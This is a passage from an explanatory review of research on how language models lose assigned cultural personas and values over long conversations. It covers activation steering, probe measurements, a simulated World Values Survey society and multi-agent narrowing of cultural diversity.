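The most effective remedy was to have another model monitor the conversation and send instructions identifying which symptoms had faded or become too strong. This slowed the decline by 87%. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the instructions addressed the same symptoms that the judges rated. A cultural equivalent would have to specify what had changed, for example that the last few replies no longer took the user's parents into account. The monitor would need a good description of the culture, and if it had the same Western default as the model it was correcting, it might not detect the problem.

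Leins and colleagues suggest that their student kept drifting when the customers did not because the student's friend never restated the assigned symptoms, whereas a customer conversation keeps returning to the customer's goal. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that models stay in a fictional character longer when the user asks about that character. It also implies that a user who often mentions local circumstances reduces drift by reminding the model of them.

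### Earlier replies as an anchor

At each turn, a model also works from its own earlier replies. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) examines their influence in conversations where the user supplies the evidence for a question piece by piece. By the end the model has all the evidence it needs, but it may already have committed to a wrong answer. The researchers hid those commitments from Qwen3-8B while leaving the user's evidence in place. This helped when the model's early wrong answer had been influencing its final one. They call this influence *self-anchored drift*.

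In a conversation about values, this anchor could preserve the influence of a bad first reply or a good one. If a model's first reply tells an Indonesian user to set boundaries with relatives, that reply becomes part of the evidence for what kind of adviser the model is, and later replies may stay consistent with it even after the user explains the family's situation. A good first reply could protect the assigned culture in the same way. That may be why Paul persisted when his description was removed after a rich conversation, since the history already contained examples of him speaking. But the anchor does not always hold, since the fictional characters in the long dialogues faded even though they also had a history of replies in character.

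### What each force predicts

Suppose GPT-4o is given a Jordanian persona and talks with a user who argues throughout for positions typical of Japan. If the persona fades, the model's answers would move toward its default, near Finland. If the user persuades the model, they would move toward Japan. If the model's own earlier replies influence it most, its answers should stay near where they were at the first turn, which is Jordan if the persona worked and Finland if it never did. An emotional conversation could also move the model away from its default character, in a direction that nobody has yet mapped onto cultures.

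These forces would also affect variety between cultures differently. Fading instructions would move Jordanian, Nigerian and Brazilian personas toward the same default, causing both narrowing and directional pull. Anchoring to earlier replies would preserve any initial differences. Insistent users could make a model's advice more varied over time if they argued for the values of their own societies, but if most of them pressed for personal autonomy, the advice would converge even if no instructions faded.

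## Model and user pulling toward different values

In October 2026, Liscio and colleagues published a study of a conflict much like the one between the Jordanian persona and its insistent user, but over values instead of cultures. They steered a model toward one of two opposed values while a second model, playing the user, pushed toward the same value or the opposite one. Because each side could push toward either value, the results help separate the effects of the instruction, the user and the model's own default.

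### The contest

Every conversation was about a decision that brought two of Schwartz's values into conflict. In five scenarios, self-direction conflicted with security. The user might be deciding whether to leave a stable job for freer but less predictable work, or whether to spend savings on a personal project. In the other five, universalism conflicted with power. For example, a manager had to choose between strengthening their own department and funding something that would help the whole organisation.

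The tested models were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Gemma 4 31B played the user. Each scenario opened with the same user message in every condition, and each conversation lasted ten turns. By default, all three tested models leaned toward universalism over power and self-direction over security. Universalism and self-direction are therefore the models' *favoured* values, and power and security are their *disfavoured* ones.

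The experiment had seven conditions. In the baseline, neither the model nor the user had a value to promote. In two others, only the user promoted a value, either the favoured or the disfavoured one. In the remaining four, the model was steered toward one of the two values, and the user pushed toward either the same value or the other one.

The researchers steered the models in four ways, two of which used prompts. In *system prompting*, they told the model at the start to emphasise a value. *Adaptive system prompting* added a judge model that scored each reply and inserted a reminder whenever the reply leaned toward the opposing value.

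The other two methods changed the model's activations directly. For *contrastive activation addition*, the researchers averaged the activations for texts labelled with one value and subtracted the average for texts labelled with its opposite. The difference is a *steering vector* $a$, which they added to the activations $h$ while the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha a$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. An adaptive version replaced it with $\alpha' = \alpha\,\sigma(-h \cdot a)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model received 12% of the full push when its activations already pointed toward the target ($h \cdot a = 2$) and 88% when they pointed away ($h \cdot a = -2$).

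With five repetitions of everything, the experiment produced 2,850 conversations.

### Reading values from activations

Liscio and colleagues measured values with a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates from a model's activations which values a text expresses. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on about 67,000 short English texts with value labels. After each reply, they ran the conversation through the model again so that the probe would not simply detect the steering vector.

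The probe's AUROC was 0.82–0.84, meaning it would score a text that expresses a value above one that does not 82–84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It graded some values much better than others. The rank correlation between its scores and graded labels was about 0.75 for security but only 0.24–0.30 for power.

The researchers rescaled each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training texts. They then subtracted the disfavoured value's score from the favoured value's score. The result, $A_t$, is the model's alignment at turn $t$, which here means its lean toward the favoured value and not its match with any human population. Two measures summarise a conversation of $T$ turns:

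$$\text{average alignment} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \qquad\qquad \text{net drift} = A_T - A_1$$

In an invented four-turn conversation, the system prompt and the user both promote security, and the model's alignment scores are −1.0, −1.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is −0.4, so the model leaned toward security overall, as instructed. Net drift is the last score minus the first, 0.5 − (−1.0) = +1.5, because the model started on the side of security and ended well on the side of self-direction.

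Net drift can also mislead, since it ignores everything between the first turn and the last. In one unsteered conversation about leaving a stable job, Llama-3.1-70B's alignment was 0.02 at the first turn, 1.38 at the seventh, and −0.22 at the tenth, after the user raised the prospect of an empty bank account. Net drift was −0.24, yet alignment was positive in eight of the ten turns. Each published figure averages 25 conversations, so a single case like this matters less.

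### Back to the default

Steering should be easiest when the user pushes in the same direction, because only the model's default works against it. The table shows net drift in conversations where the only value anyone promoted was the one the model disfavours. A positive number means the model moved back toward the value it prefers.

| Model and promoted value | User alone | User and system prompt | User and adaptive prompt | User and vector | User and adaptive vector |
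|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, power | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.13 | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, power | −0.24 | 0.94 | 0.56 | −0.44 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B, security | −1.18 | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, security | 0.09 | 1.25 | 1.04 | −0.48 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

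With an ordinary system prompt, five of the six figures are positive. Llama-3.1-8B drifted 1.15 toward universalism while its prompt and user both promoted power, and 1.25 toward self-direction while both promoted security. These results are the closest to the concern about culture, because the model drifted toward its default over ten turns even though the prompt and the user both promoted a different value.

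In the power scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B moved further toward power over the first three or four turns, then reversed, and by turn 7 it had crossed zero to the universalism side. A test that stopped at turn 4 would have shown a success that was still growing. The crossing deserves less weight than the change of direction, because the position of zero depends on which texts were in the training set. Net drift is unaffected by that choice, since the training averages cancel when one turn is subtracted from another.

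User pressure explains little of Llama-3.1-8B's return. When the user promoted the favoured value against the system prompt, the model's net drift was 1.44 and 1.56, only about 0.3 more than when the user supported the prompt. Without a system prompt, the same power-promoting and security-promoting users produced almost no net drift. The most likely explanation for the return is that the system prompt's influence faded.

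The prompt wearing off cannot fully explain this. In the power scenarios, users alone kept the models on the power side on average, so a model whose prompt had worn off should have stayed there. Perhaps a simulated user whose adviser already agrees has less reason to keep pressing the point, which leaves more room for the model's default, but the experiment did not test this.

The published figures also allow a rough check for narrowing, by comparing conversations in which prompt and user both promoted universalism with those in which both promoted power. The change in the gap between the two groups is the difference between their net drifts. For Llama-3.1-8B, these drifts were 0.36 and 1.15, so the gap shrank by 0.79. Across the three models and two value pairs, the gap shrank by 0.66 to 1.30 in five of six cases with an ordinary system prompt. With either kind of steering vector, it grew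 in five of six. It grew in all six when only the users had values to promote, which is unsurprising because those conversations all began with the same message.

### Where the default gives way

In those user-only conversations, the models generally moved toward the value the user promoted. This shift was enough to reverse their average lean for universalism and power, but not for self-direction and security, where the default was stronger.

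When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, average alignment favoured the model's default in 39 of 48 cases. It made no consistent difference whether the user or the steering matched the default. However, a single reply can strongly affect an average. When a system prompt promoted self-direction and the user promoted security, Qwen's alignment was 2.10 at the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. The first reply contributed 0.21 to the ten-turn average, and the other nine together contributed between 0.09 and 0.36.

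Qwen's unsteered conversations are the clearest evidence that models do not generally return to their default values. In the self-direction and security scenarios, Qwen favoured self-direction, but its net drift was −0.87, away from that value. The drift was −0.70 even when the user promoted self-direction, and −1.39 when a system prompt did too. In each case Qwen endorsed self-direction strongly at first and then more mildly. Its average stayed positive in the unsteered conversations, so its preference weakened but did not reverse. With universalism and power, unsteered Qwen instead drifted 0.97 toward its default.

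A conversation about a family dispute could follow Qwen's pattern, where the first reply focuses entirely on personal autonomy and later replies emphasize it less as the user adds details. Researchers who saw only the first reply would overestimate how Western the whole conversation was.

### Vectors that hold and text that breaks

Every figure in the table's two vector columns is negative, which means that the models moved toward the intended value or stayed near where they began. However, the quality of the text often fell. A model judge rated the replies from 0 to 100 for fluency and relevance. When the ordinary vector for security was applied and the user pushed the same way, Qwen's rating fell from 83.5 to 25.0 and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 92.9 to 28.5. The replies became repetitive. By the fifth turn of one conversation, Llama-3.1-70B was repeating "lack of lack of".

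The probe gave that reply a score of 0.87, the same as the model's sensible opening reply. Repetitive text also produces nearly constant readings, so a broken model can look like one with very steady values. The steering vectors and the probe came from the same labelled texts, which may make vector steering look more effective than it is.

Steering vectors did not always reduce coherence much. Llama-3.1-70B moved 0.44 toward power while its coherence fell only from 92.6 to 91.7. Both Llama models lost coherence when the vector pointed toward universalism, which they already favoured, so the losses did not come only from pushing against a default. For Llama-3.1-8B in the security scenarios, raising the steering strength $\alpha$ from 4 to 5 barely changed average alignment, from −0.33 to −0.35, but reduced coherence from 28.5 to 11.6.

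Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern over twenty turns in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They had Qwen3-8B express assigned concepts while the user asked neutral follow-up questions. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71%. With contrastive activation addition, it fell from 36% to 10%, again because of repetition. With their own method, which first removes from the vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, it fell from 93% to 80%. A vector can therefore keep working over many turns while the text stays fluent, at least when the user doesn't argue against the concept.

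### From values to cultures

How much the experiment reveals about culture depends on which two values it compares. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared value rankings from 63 nations. Universalism ranked near the top and power ranked last in the representative national samples, and also among teachers and students. A drift from power toward universalism is therefore not evidence of a pull toward American culture.

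Self-direction and security are more informative. People in the representative samples rated the two about equally. Black African teachers and students rated self-direction unusually low and conformity highest of all, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. A model that returned to self-direction would therefore move further from these groups than from most others. This fits the especially wide gap Jeripity Venkata found between models' advice and Nigerian survey answers.

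A better pair of opposing values for studying culture might be self-direction and conformity. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement between countries overall, and concluded that only conformity behaves like a value shared within a culture. The existing probe could already track conformity, which had the highest rank correlation with the labels, about 0.80, of any of the ten values. Conformity is also closer to the choice Barkin's friend faced about how much to defer to relatives.

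Schwartz and Bardi caution that comparisons between cultures need dimensions derived from differences between cultures, as the two axes of the WVS map are. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along these axes toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They measured the probability of each answer to two-option dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. Combining a steering vector with a detailed country prompt brought the models closer to the survey positions than either did alone. But for each unit that a vector moved a model along the intended axis, the model also moved 0.72–0.81 units along the other. This may partly reflect the correlation between the two axes among real countries (0.47). Still, it means a model could drift on both religion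 and personal freedom when the conversation pushed it on only one of them.

Representing a culture also takes knowledge. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors were slightly better than prompts at giving Llama 3.1 8B a personality trait (90.8 vs. 87.9) but far worse at making it imitate public figures (51.4 vs. 89.1). To advise an Indonesian family, a model needs to know what *malu* means in a quarrel, and pushing it toward security or conformity would not give it that knowledge. If representing a culture is more like imitating a public figure than adopting a trait, the only methods that resisted drift in this experiment would be poor at it.

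The probe adds another uncertainty because it measures the model's activations, not the advice the user receives. In two conversations about leaving a job, Llama-3.1-70B had an alignment of exactly 1.38 at turn 7. In one, it asked whether the user preferred uncertainty with "a sense of purpose and autonomy" or stagnation. In the other, it endorsed the user's idea of keeping some benefits by working part-time for the current employer, which many readers would call a compromise. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the probe against human judgements.

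A probe reading may also change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones inside Google's Gemma 3. After a few turns of conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probes rated false answers on that topic as true, while readings for general science questions stayed about the same. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which side was being argued. A model told to champion power is also playing a side, and its probe was trained only on standalone texts, so part of the measured drift could be a change in what the probe detects. The problem may be smaller here because career advice is much tamer than the role-play that produced these flips.

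Scoring the text avoids this difficulty. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier to find Schwartz's values in generated dialogue, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model says it would encourage with those in the advice it then writes. If a classifier found the same reversal in Llama-3.1-8B's replies around turn 7, the case that the model returns to its default would be much stronger.

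Real users can also change their minds, unlike the simulated user, Gemma, which had instructions to keep promoting its value for all ten turns. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 people, found that conversations with language models temporarily shifted participants' own priorities toward values with a personal focus. A person who began by defending family obligation might be arguing for personal boundaries by the tenth turn, and a model that followed its user would then be doing the same.

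## A simulated society built from the World Values Survey

Liscio and colleagues had models promote one value at a time, but people hold many values at once. Atif, Saha and Choudhury simulated people based on real World Values Survey respondents and had them discuss everyday issues over several conversations. Most personas failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, and few changed much afterwards.

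### From survey respondents to conversations

Atif and colleagues used a language model to turn each respondent's background details, such as country, religion, education and occupation, into a named persona with a short biography. They then placed each persona on the survey's two axes, as traditional, balanced or secular-rational on one and as survival, balanced or self-expression on the other. They also gave each persona a communication style, such as persuasive or receptive.

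The 1,238 personas held 3,895 cross-cultural conversations, about six per persona. Each was a private discussion in English between two members of a social-media group. The topic depended on occupation, so farm workers discussed irrigation limits and students discussed tuition fees.

Before each reply, the model had to estimate the other person's values, decide how convincing their position was and consider whether its persona should rethink its values. Each reply could be at most 30 words. After each conversation, a model summarised the arguments and any changes of position, and a persona's later prompts included its past discussions as a memory.

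A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated what each persona had said on a five-point scale for each axis, for example from strongly traditional to strongly secular-rational. It rated the persona's first two conversations and its whole history separately. Atif and colleagues compared the first rating with the assigned profile to measure instantiation, and the second rating with the first to measure drift.

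### Failure within two conversations

If the judge rates a persona with traditional values as balanced, the persona is still faithful under *lenient* scoring, because it has not crossed to the secular side, but unfaithful under *strict* scoring, because it no longer leans traditional. The table gives the percentage of personas that were faithful in the first two conversations and the percentage that drifted from that starting point.

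| Model | Faithful: strict | Faithful: lenient | Drifted: strict | Drifted: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6 | 47.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1 | 37.1 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also have trouble representing a country on request. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 101 questions derived from the survey, and reported that mentioning a country often changed their answers substantially, but not always toward the answers of that country's people.

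A persuasive communication style was the strongest and most consistent predictor of failure. It multiplied the odds of failure by 5.04 for GPT-4o, 3.29 for Gemini and 3.26 for Gemma. A persona with an otherwise even chance of failing would fail 83% of the time with GPT-4o and about 77% of the time with the other two. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling a model to persuade leads it to use generic arguments instead of ones that suit the persona. An assistant giving family advice isn't told to persuade, so it might fail less often than these personas did.

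A persona's country did not significantly predict how faithful any of the models was. Its cultural region mattered only for GPT-4o, which was more faithful with Latin American personas. However, this analysis already accounted for the assigned values, which capture much of what differs between countries.

### Values without biographies

Atif and colleagues repeated the simulation with 82 personas that had assigned values but no demographic details. Strict faithfulness rose by 26.8 points to 71.0% for GPT-4o, by 23.7 points to 68.3% for Gemini, and by 6.9 points to 39.0% for Gemma. Gemma's rise is within the sampling error for a group this small.

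The biographies may have interfered with the values, as Atif and colleagues suggest. A model that reads about an elderly farmer's religion and schooling may express its stereotype of such a person instead of the values in the prompt. But the 82 personas were also a different mix from those in the full simulation, because the researchers chose them to cover every combination of values. Personas with a balanced position appear to have been the hardest to represent in the full simulation, so a sample with fewer of them would score higher even with biographies. The published results do not include a test of the same 82 personas with their biographies, so the size of the biographies' effect is uncertain.

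Other studies suggest that demographic details are more often redundant than harmful. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) predicted survey answers in ten countries and territories. Descriptions of a person's values worked better than descriptions of age, gender and education, and adding nationality to the values helped only a little. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found no consistent benefit from demographic details on American survey questions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), removing demographic and personality information had no consistent effect on how closely models matched changes in people's opinions.

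A fuller description of a person's values may help more than removing the biography. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated 480 survey respondents from 12 countries, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also one of the models in the simulated society. Fourteen model "experts" each summarised one area of a respondent's answers, such as religion or migration, and the combined summaries became the persona's prompt. The personas then filled in the questionnaire with 90.78% accuracy, or 90.54% without the demographic summary.

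That is largely an open-book test, because the prompt summarised the answers the model had to reproduce. Accuracy fell to 57.4% when Wang and colleagues withheld the summary of the area being tested, and to 54.8% when they also withheld demographics. Demographic details therefore helped somewhat when the model had to guess a value, but hardly at all when the prompt described it. Atif and colleagues' personas had only a position on each of two broad axes, so a model has to work out what "traditional" implies for an irrigation policy.

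### Where the personas ended up

The largest movement among the unfaithful personas was not toward secular and self-expression values, which is where a reversion to a Western liberal default should have taken them. The table shows the percentage of personas in two groups, first as assigned and then as the judge rated their whole history.

| Group | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
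|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Balanced on both axes | 19.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Jordan lies in the traditional, survival-oriented corner of the values map, about as far as possible from GPT-4o's survey default near Finland. Much of the growth in this corner came from personas with traditional values and a balanced position on the other axis, whom the judge rated as survival-oriented. This happened to 12.8% of all personas with GPT-4o, 20.5% with Gemini and 21.2% with Gemma. Many of the failures were therefore moderate personas who came out as less moderate, not personas who had adopted the opposite values.

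Some combinations that were rare among the assigned profiles also became more common, including secular values with self-expression values and secular values with survival values. Far fewer members of the society held values near the middle, but they did not all converge on the same values.

The failure rates are also mixed evidence for a Western default. Personas with survival values had lower odds of failure than personas with self-expression values, about a quarter as high with GPT-4o and about a ninth as high with the other two models. A pull toward Western liberal values should have produced the opposite result. On the other axis, secular personas had lower odds of failure than traditional ones with all three models, as expected from a Western default.

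These movements are measured from the assigned profile to the final rating, so they are mostly not drift. Very few personas changed category after their first two conversations, so the society's makeup was mostly settled by then.

The topics may explain part of the shift toward survival values. The judge's instructions defined these values in terms of economic security, stability and avoiding risk. The 15 topics included crop prices, unemployment benefits, retirement ages and job losses to automation, and none was about religion, abortion or obedience to parents. A Swedish farmer with strong self-expression values would probably mention economic security when discussing crop prices. The topics cannot explain the whole shift, because the survival-oriented group grew much more with Gemma than with GPT-4o. But Atif and colleagues neither had real survey respondents discuss the same topics nor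 scored the models on them without a persona, so their results cannot separate the effect of the topics from the model's own tendency.

A model's default answers to the survey do not predict this end point either. When Abels and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B, a larger relative of Gemma-4-E4B, to answer the survey as a typical human, its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries.

### Can the low drift figure be trusted?

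The rating for the whole history includes the first two conversations, which dilutes any later change. Suppose a persona scores −1.2, −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 over six conversations, on a scale from −2 (strongly traditional) to 2 (strongly secular-rational). It moves from about "leaning traditional" (−1) to nearly "balanced" (0), but its average is −1.1 over the first two conversations and −0.7 over all six. Both averages round to −1, so the comparison would show no drift.

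In general, if a persona's average score is $b$ over its first two conversations and $l$ over the rest of its $n$ conversations, the measured change is

$$\frac{2b+(n-2)l}{n}-b=\frac{n-2}{n}(l-b)$$

With six conversations, this is two-thirds of the difference between the early and later averages. The dilution may have been weaker in practice, because the instructions asked for the persona's orientation at the end of its history and the judge may have given later conversations more weight. *SPASM* (2026) avoids the problem by asking personas a set of questions before the interaction, repeating them at intervals and comparing each answer with the original.

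The categories also hide small shifts. Strict scoring does not distinguish "strongly traditional" from "leaning traditional", and lenient scoring treats both as compatible with "balanced". Under lenient scoring, a persona could move from strongly traditional to balanced without counting as having drifted.

The judge's two ratings were not independent. The published prompt asks for both in one reply, with the rating for the whole history first, so the judge could already see that rating when it rated the first two conversations. Earlier ratings can influence model judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 rated several qualities of a text in one reply, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and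 colleagues (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen low score, labelled as an earlier rating of a revised text. Seven of eight models then gave the text a lower score on average than they did without it.

The judge's agreement with people was also limited. Atif and colleagues compared its ratings of 40 conversations with those of two human annotators, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.67 for one annotator and 0.35 for the other, so many personas were probably borderline cases. Independent ratings of borderline cases would often differ by chance, but only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas changed category. This suggests that the two ratings were not independent, because of the shared text and perhaps the shared reply.

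The simulation also made drift less likely. The prompt for each reply contained the persona's description and values, so the model never had to rely on an instruction from many turns earlier. It also included a reminder that "values are deeply ingrained" and take repeated engagement to change. This reminder may account for some of the measured stability.

The drift rates also include personas that never expressed their assigned values and so could not lose them. If every persona that drifted had started out faithful under strict scoring, about 4% of the faithful personas would have drifted with GPT-4o, 9% with Gemini and 20% with Gemma. These are upper limits on the measured loss, but Gemma's is high enough that its low overall drift rate is not very reassuring.

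Other evidence on whether personas stay stable later in a conversation is mixed. Wang and colleagues had eight personas and an unprompted model debate for 40 rounds, and each participant rated its agreement with the topic after every round. When the topic was whether to accept newcomers, the ratings of the native-born American and Russian personas stayed below 50 out of 100, while the unprompted model remained the most accepting. *Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction* reports the reverse of the pattern Atif and colleagues found, with personas that represented their background information well but drifted during exchanges. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can describe a persona's job and home town correctly without sharing that person's values.

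Even with these objections, late drift was probably less common than early failure in this simulation. Under strict scoring, between 55% and 68% of personas were already unfaithful after two conversations. Late drift would match that only if its true rate were about 11 times the measured rate for Gemma, 14 times for Gemini and 29 times for GPT-4o. The judge's errors affect the exact percentages, but they would have to be very lopsided to hide that drift was more common than early failure.

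The finding is harder to apply to a single long conversation. Atif and colleagues counted an average of 9.59 turns per conversation in the simulation, so the "initial" rating covers about 19 turns. A persona that expressed its values in the first reply and lost them by the tenth would count as never having expressed them. Other studies have found that assigned instructions and characters fade over about that many turns, so some of the early failure could be drift before the first measurement. Scoring the first reply separately would show how much of the failure was drift.

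## Agents from five cultures who see each other's answers

Xu and colleagues measured whether personas from different cultures became more alike. Atif and colleagues' method could not show this, because it compared each persona with its own assigned values. Xu and colleagues gave each of five copies of a model a nationality (Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian or New Zealander) and calculated how far apart the five sets of survey answers were. Copies like these, each with its own role, are usually called *agents*.

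### Diversity as a distance

The agents answered 223 WVS questions, with an instruction to follow the typical values of their culture. Let $x_k$ and $y_k$ be the numbers of the options that two agents chose on question $k$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the largest possible difference on that question (3 if it has four options). The distance between the agents is

$$d(x,y)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

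Suppose the Brazilian agent answers two four-point questions with 1 and 4, and the Chinese agent answers both with 3. The differences are 2 and 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.53. The distance ranges from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers at opposite ends of every scale.

A group's *value diversity* is the average distance between all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100. If a Mexican agent answered 2 and 4, it would be 0.24 from the Brazilian agent and 0.33 from the Chinese one, and the group of three would score 37. Because the formula squares the differences, large disagreements count for more than small ones. Two agents score 33 if they are one option apart on every four-point question, or if they take opposite extremes on one question in nine and agree on the rest.

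### Too similar from the start

To get a human baseline, Xu and colleagues replaced each agent's answers with the most common answers in its country. These scored 44.07, and all 18 models they tested scored lower, from 20.44 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 28.75. Newer models were not reliably more diverse. The score fell from 34.98 for Llama 3.1 70B to 23.60 for Llama 4 Scout, but rose over three generations of Qwen.

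The choice of countries does not explain the shortfall. With three recent models, Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 groups of five from 19 countries, and the most diverse group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model. The shortfall may also affect decisions. When agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 voted on which of 13 public projects to fund, the least diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects and the most diverse group spread them widely. But the two groups represented different countries, which alone could explain the contrast.

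Models whose agents matched their countries better were not clearly more or less diverse: the correlation between alignment and diversity across the 18 models was −0.12. Alignment is 100 minus an agent's distance from its own country's answers, measured on the same scale as diversity. The same alignment can go with very different levels of diversity. Suppose two countries are 44 points apart and each agent has an alignment of 75, which puts it 25 points from its country. The agents could give identical answers if both err toward the other country, or be 94 points apart if both err away from it. With an alignment of 95, they would have to be between 34 and 54 points apart, so alignment limits diversity to a narrow range only when it is very high.

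With just 18 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate trade-off, like the one among the small models in the single-question tests, is still possible.

### Five rounds of exposure

Xu and colleagues then had the agents answer again, using models from six families. Before each question, an agent saw how the other four had answered it in the previous round. In the prompt, the researchers labelled each answer with its culture, introduced the answers as coming from "people of other cultures" and told the agent that it could consider them.

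After one round, every group had lost diversity, by 1.27 points on average. Alignment generally rose, but by much less. Over five rounds, the Claude Opus 4.7 group's diversity stayed near its level after round one, while many other groups kept losing diversity, with some fluctuation. No group returned to its starting diversity, and alignment showed no consistent trend.

Social identity theory, from psychology, suggests the opposite result, because contact with outsiders can make people emphasise what distinguishes their own group. Models do respond to group labels. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 models answer factual and reasoning questions after seeing seven participants agree on a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time without group labels, 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged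 to a different one. The "other cultures" label may therefore have reduced agreement in Xu and colleagues' experiment. However, outsiders don't always have less influence. When the outsiders were human, the rate was 11.8%, not clearly different from the rate without labels.

### Is 1.27 points a lot?

The fall is about 4% of the average starting score, the same as if every agent had moved 4% of the way toward the group's average answer. The average model was already 15 points below the human reference, so one round of exposure widened that gap by about a twelfth.

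The fall also looks small beside the random variation in models' answers. To measure that variation, Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese, so that any differences between them came from chance. Nine models scored between 4.57 and 15.21. (The paper's main text gives the lower end as 6.98, but its appendix lists that figure under a second diversity measure, which averages only the shortest links needed to connect all the agents.)

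It would be a mistake to conclude that a change of 1.27 is lost in noise of this size. These scores show how much randomness adds to a group's diversity, and it adds something both before and after exposure. They do not show how much the diversity score would vary if someone repeated the experiment. If the randomness is independent of culture, squared distances add up. A group with a true cultural diversity of 28.3 and noise of 10 would score

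$$\sqrt{28.3^2+10^2}\approx 30$$

and would keep scoring about 30 if nothing changed. Since a score combines 223 questions and ten pairs of agents, a rough calculation that treats the questions as independent suggests that chance would move it by only about half a point between runs. It is also unlikely that chance would make every group fall. With six groups and even odds of rising or falling, that would happen once in 64 times.

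Exposure might also reduce the noise, because a model that sees four other answers may choose its own less randomly. If the noise in this example fell from 10 to 5 while the cultural differences stayed the same, the score would drop from 30 to 28.7. That drop is as large as the effect Xu and colleagues found, but it would involve no cultural narrowing. Letting five Chinese agents see one another's answers would test this explanation, but Xu and colleagues report the all-Chinese scores only for agents that answered independently.

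In the static comparison with people, the noise makes the models look better than they are. Subtracting the noise directly from the score would overcorrect, because noise of 10 raises the score in the example by only 1.7 points.

### Exposure or repetition

Agents might also become more alike just by answering again. Xu and colleagues have no comparison group that repeats the survey without seeing other answers. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison, although its agents differed in occupation and assigned opinion instead of culture. Groups of 25 agents, running on three small open models, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents also started from the same first replies but then saw only their own.

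A second model scored each reply from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and the variance of these scores measured how spread out the opinions were. The variance started at 0.573 on average.

| What each agent read | Variance at round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own last reply | 0.324 | 44% |
| Its own and about six others, mostly neighbours on a ring | 0.165 | 70% |
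| Its own and about seven others, mostly from its half of the group | 0.097 | 82% |
| Its own and all 24 others | 0.075 | 86% |

The groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs, so seeing each other's answers did reduce variance. But the solo agents lost variance too, and without the solo runs, the groups' entire loss would have seemed to come from seeing each other's answers. Nearly all the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds, perhaps because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

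People seem to change their answers less when they repeat a task alone. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts, such as the number of assaults in Switzerland, five times in a row. The diversity of estimates fell sharply among students who saw other people's estimates and hardly changed among those who did not. A solo comparison is therefore especially important for models.

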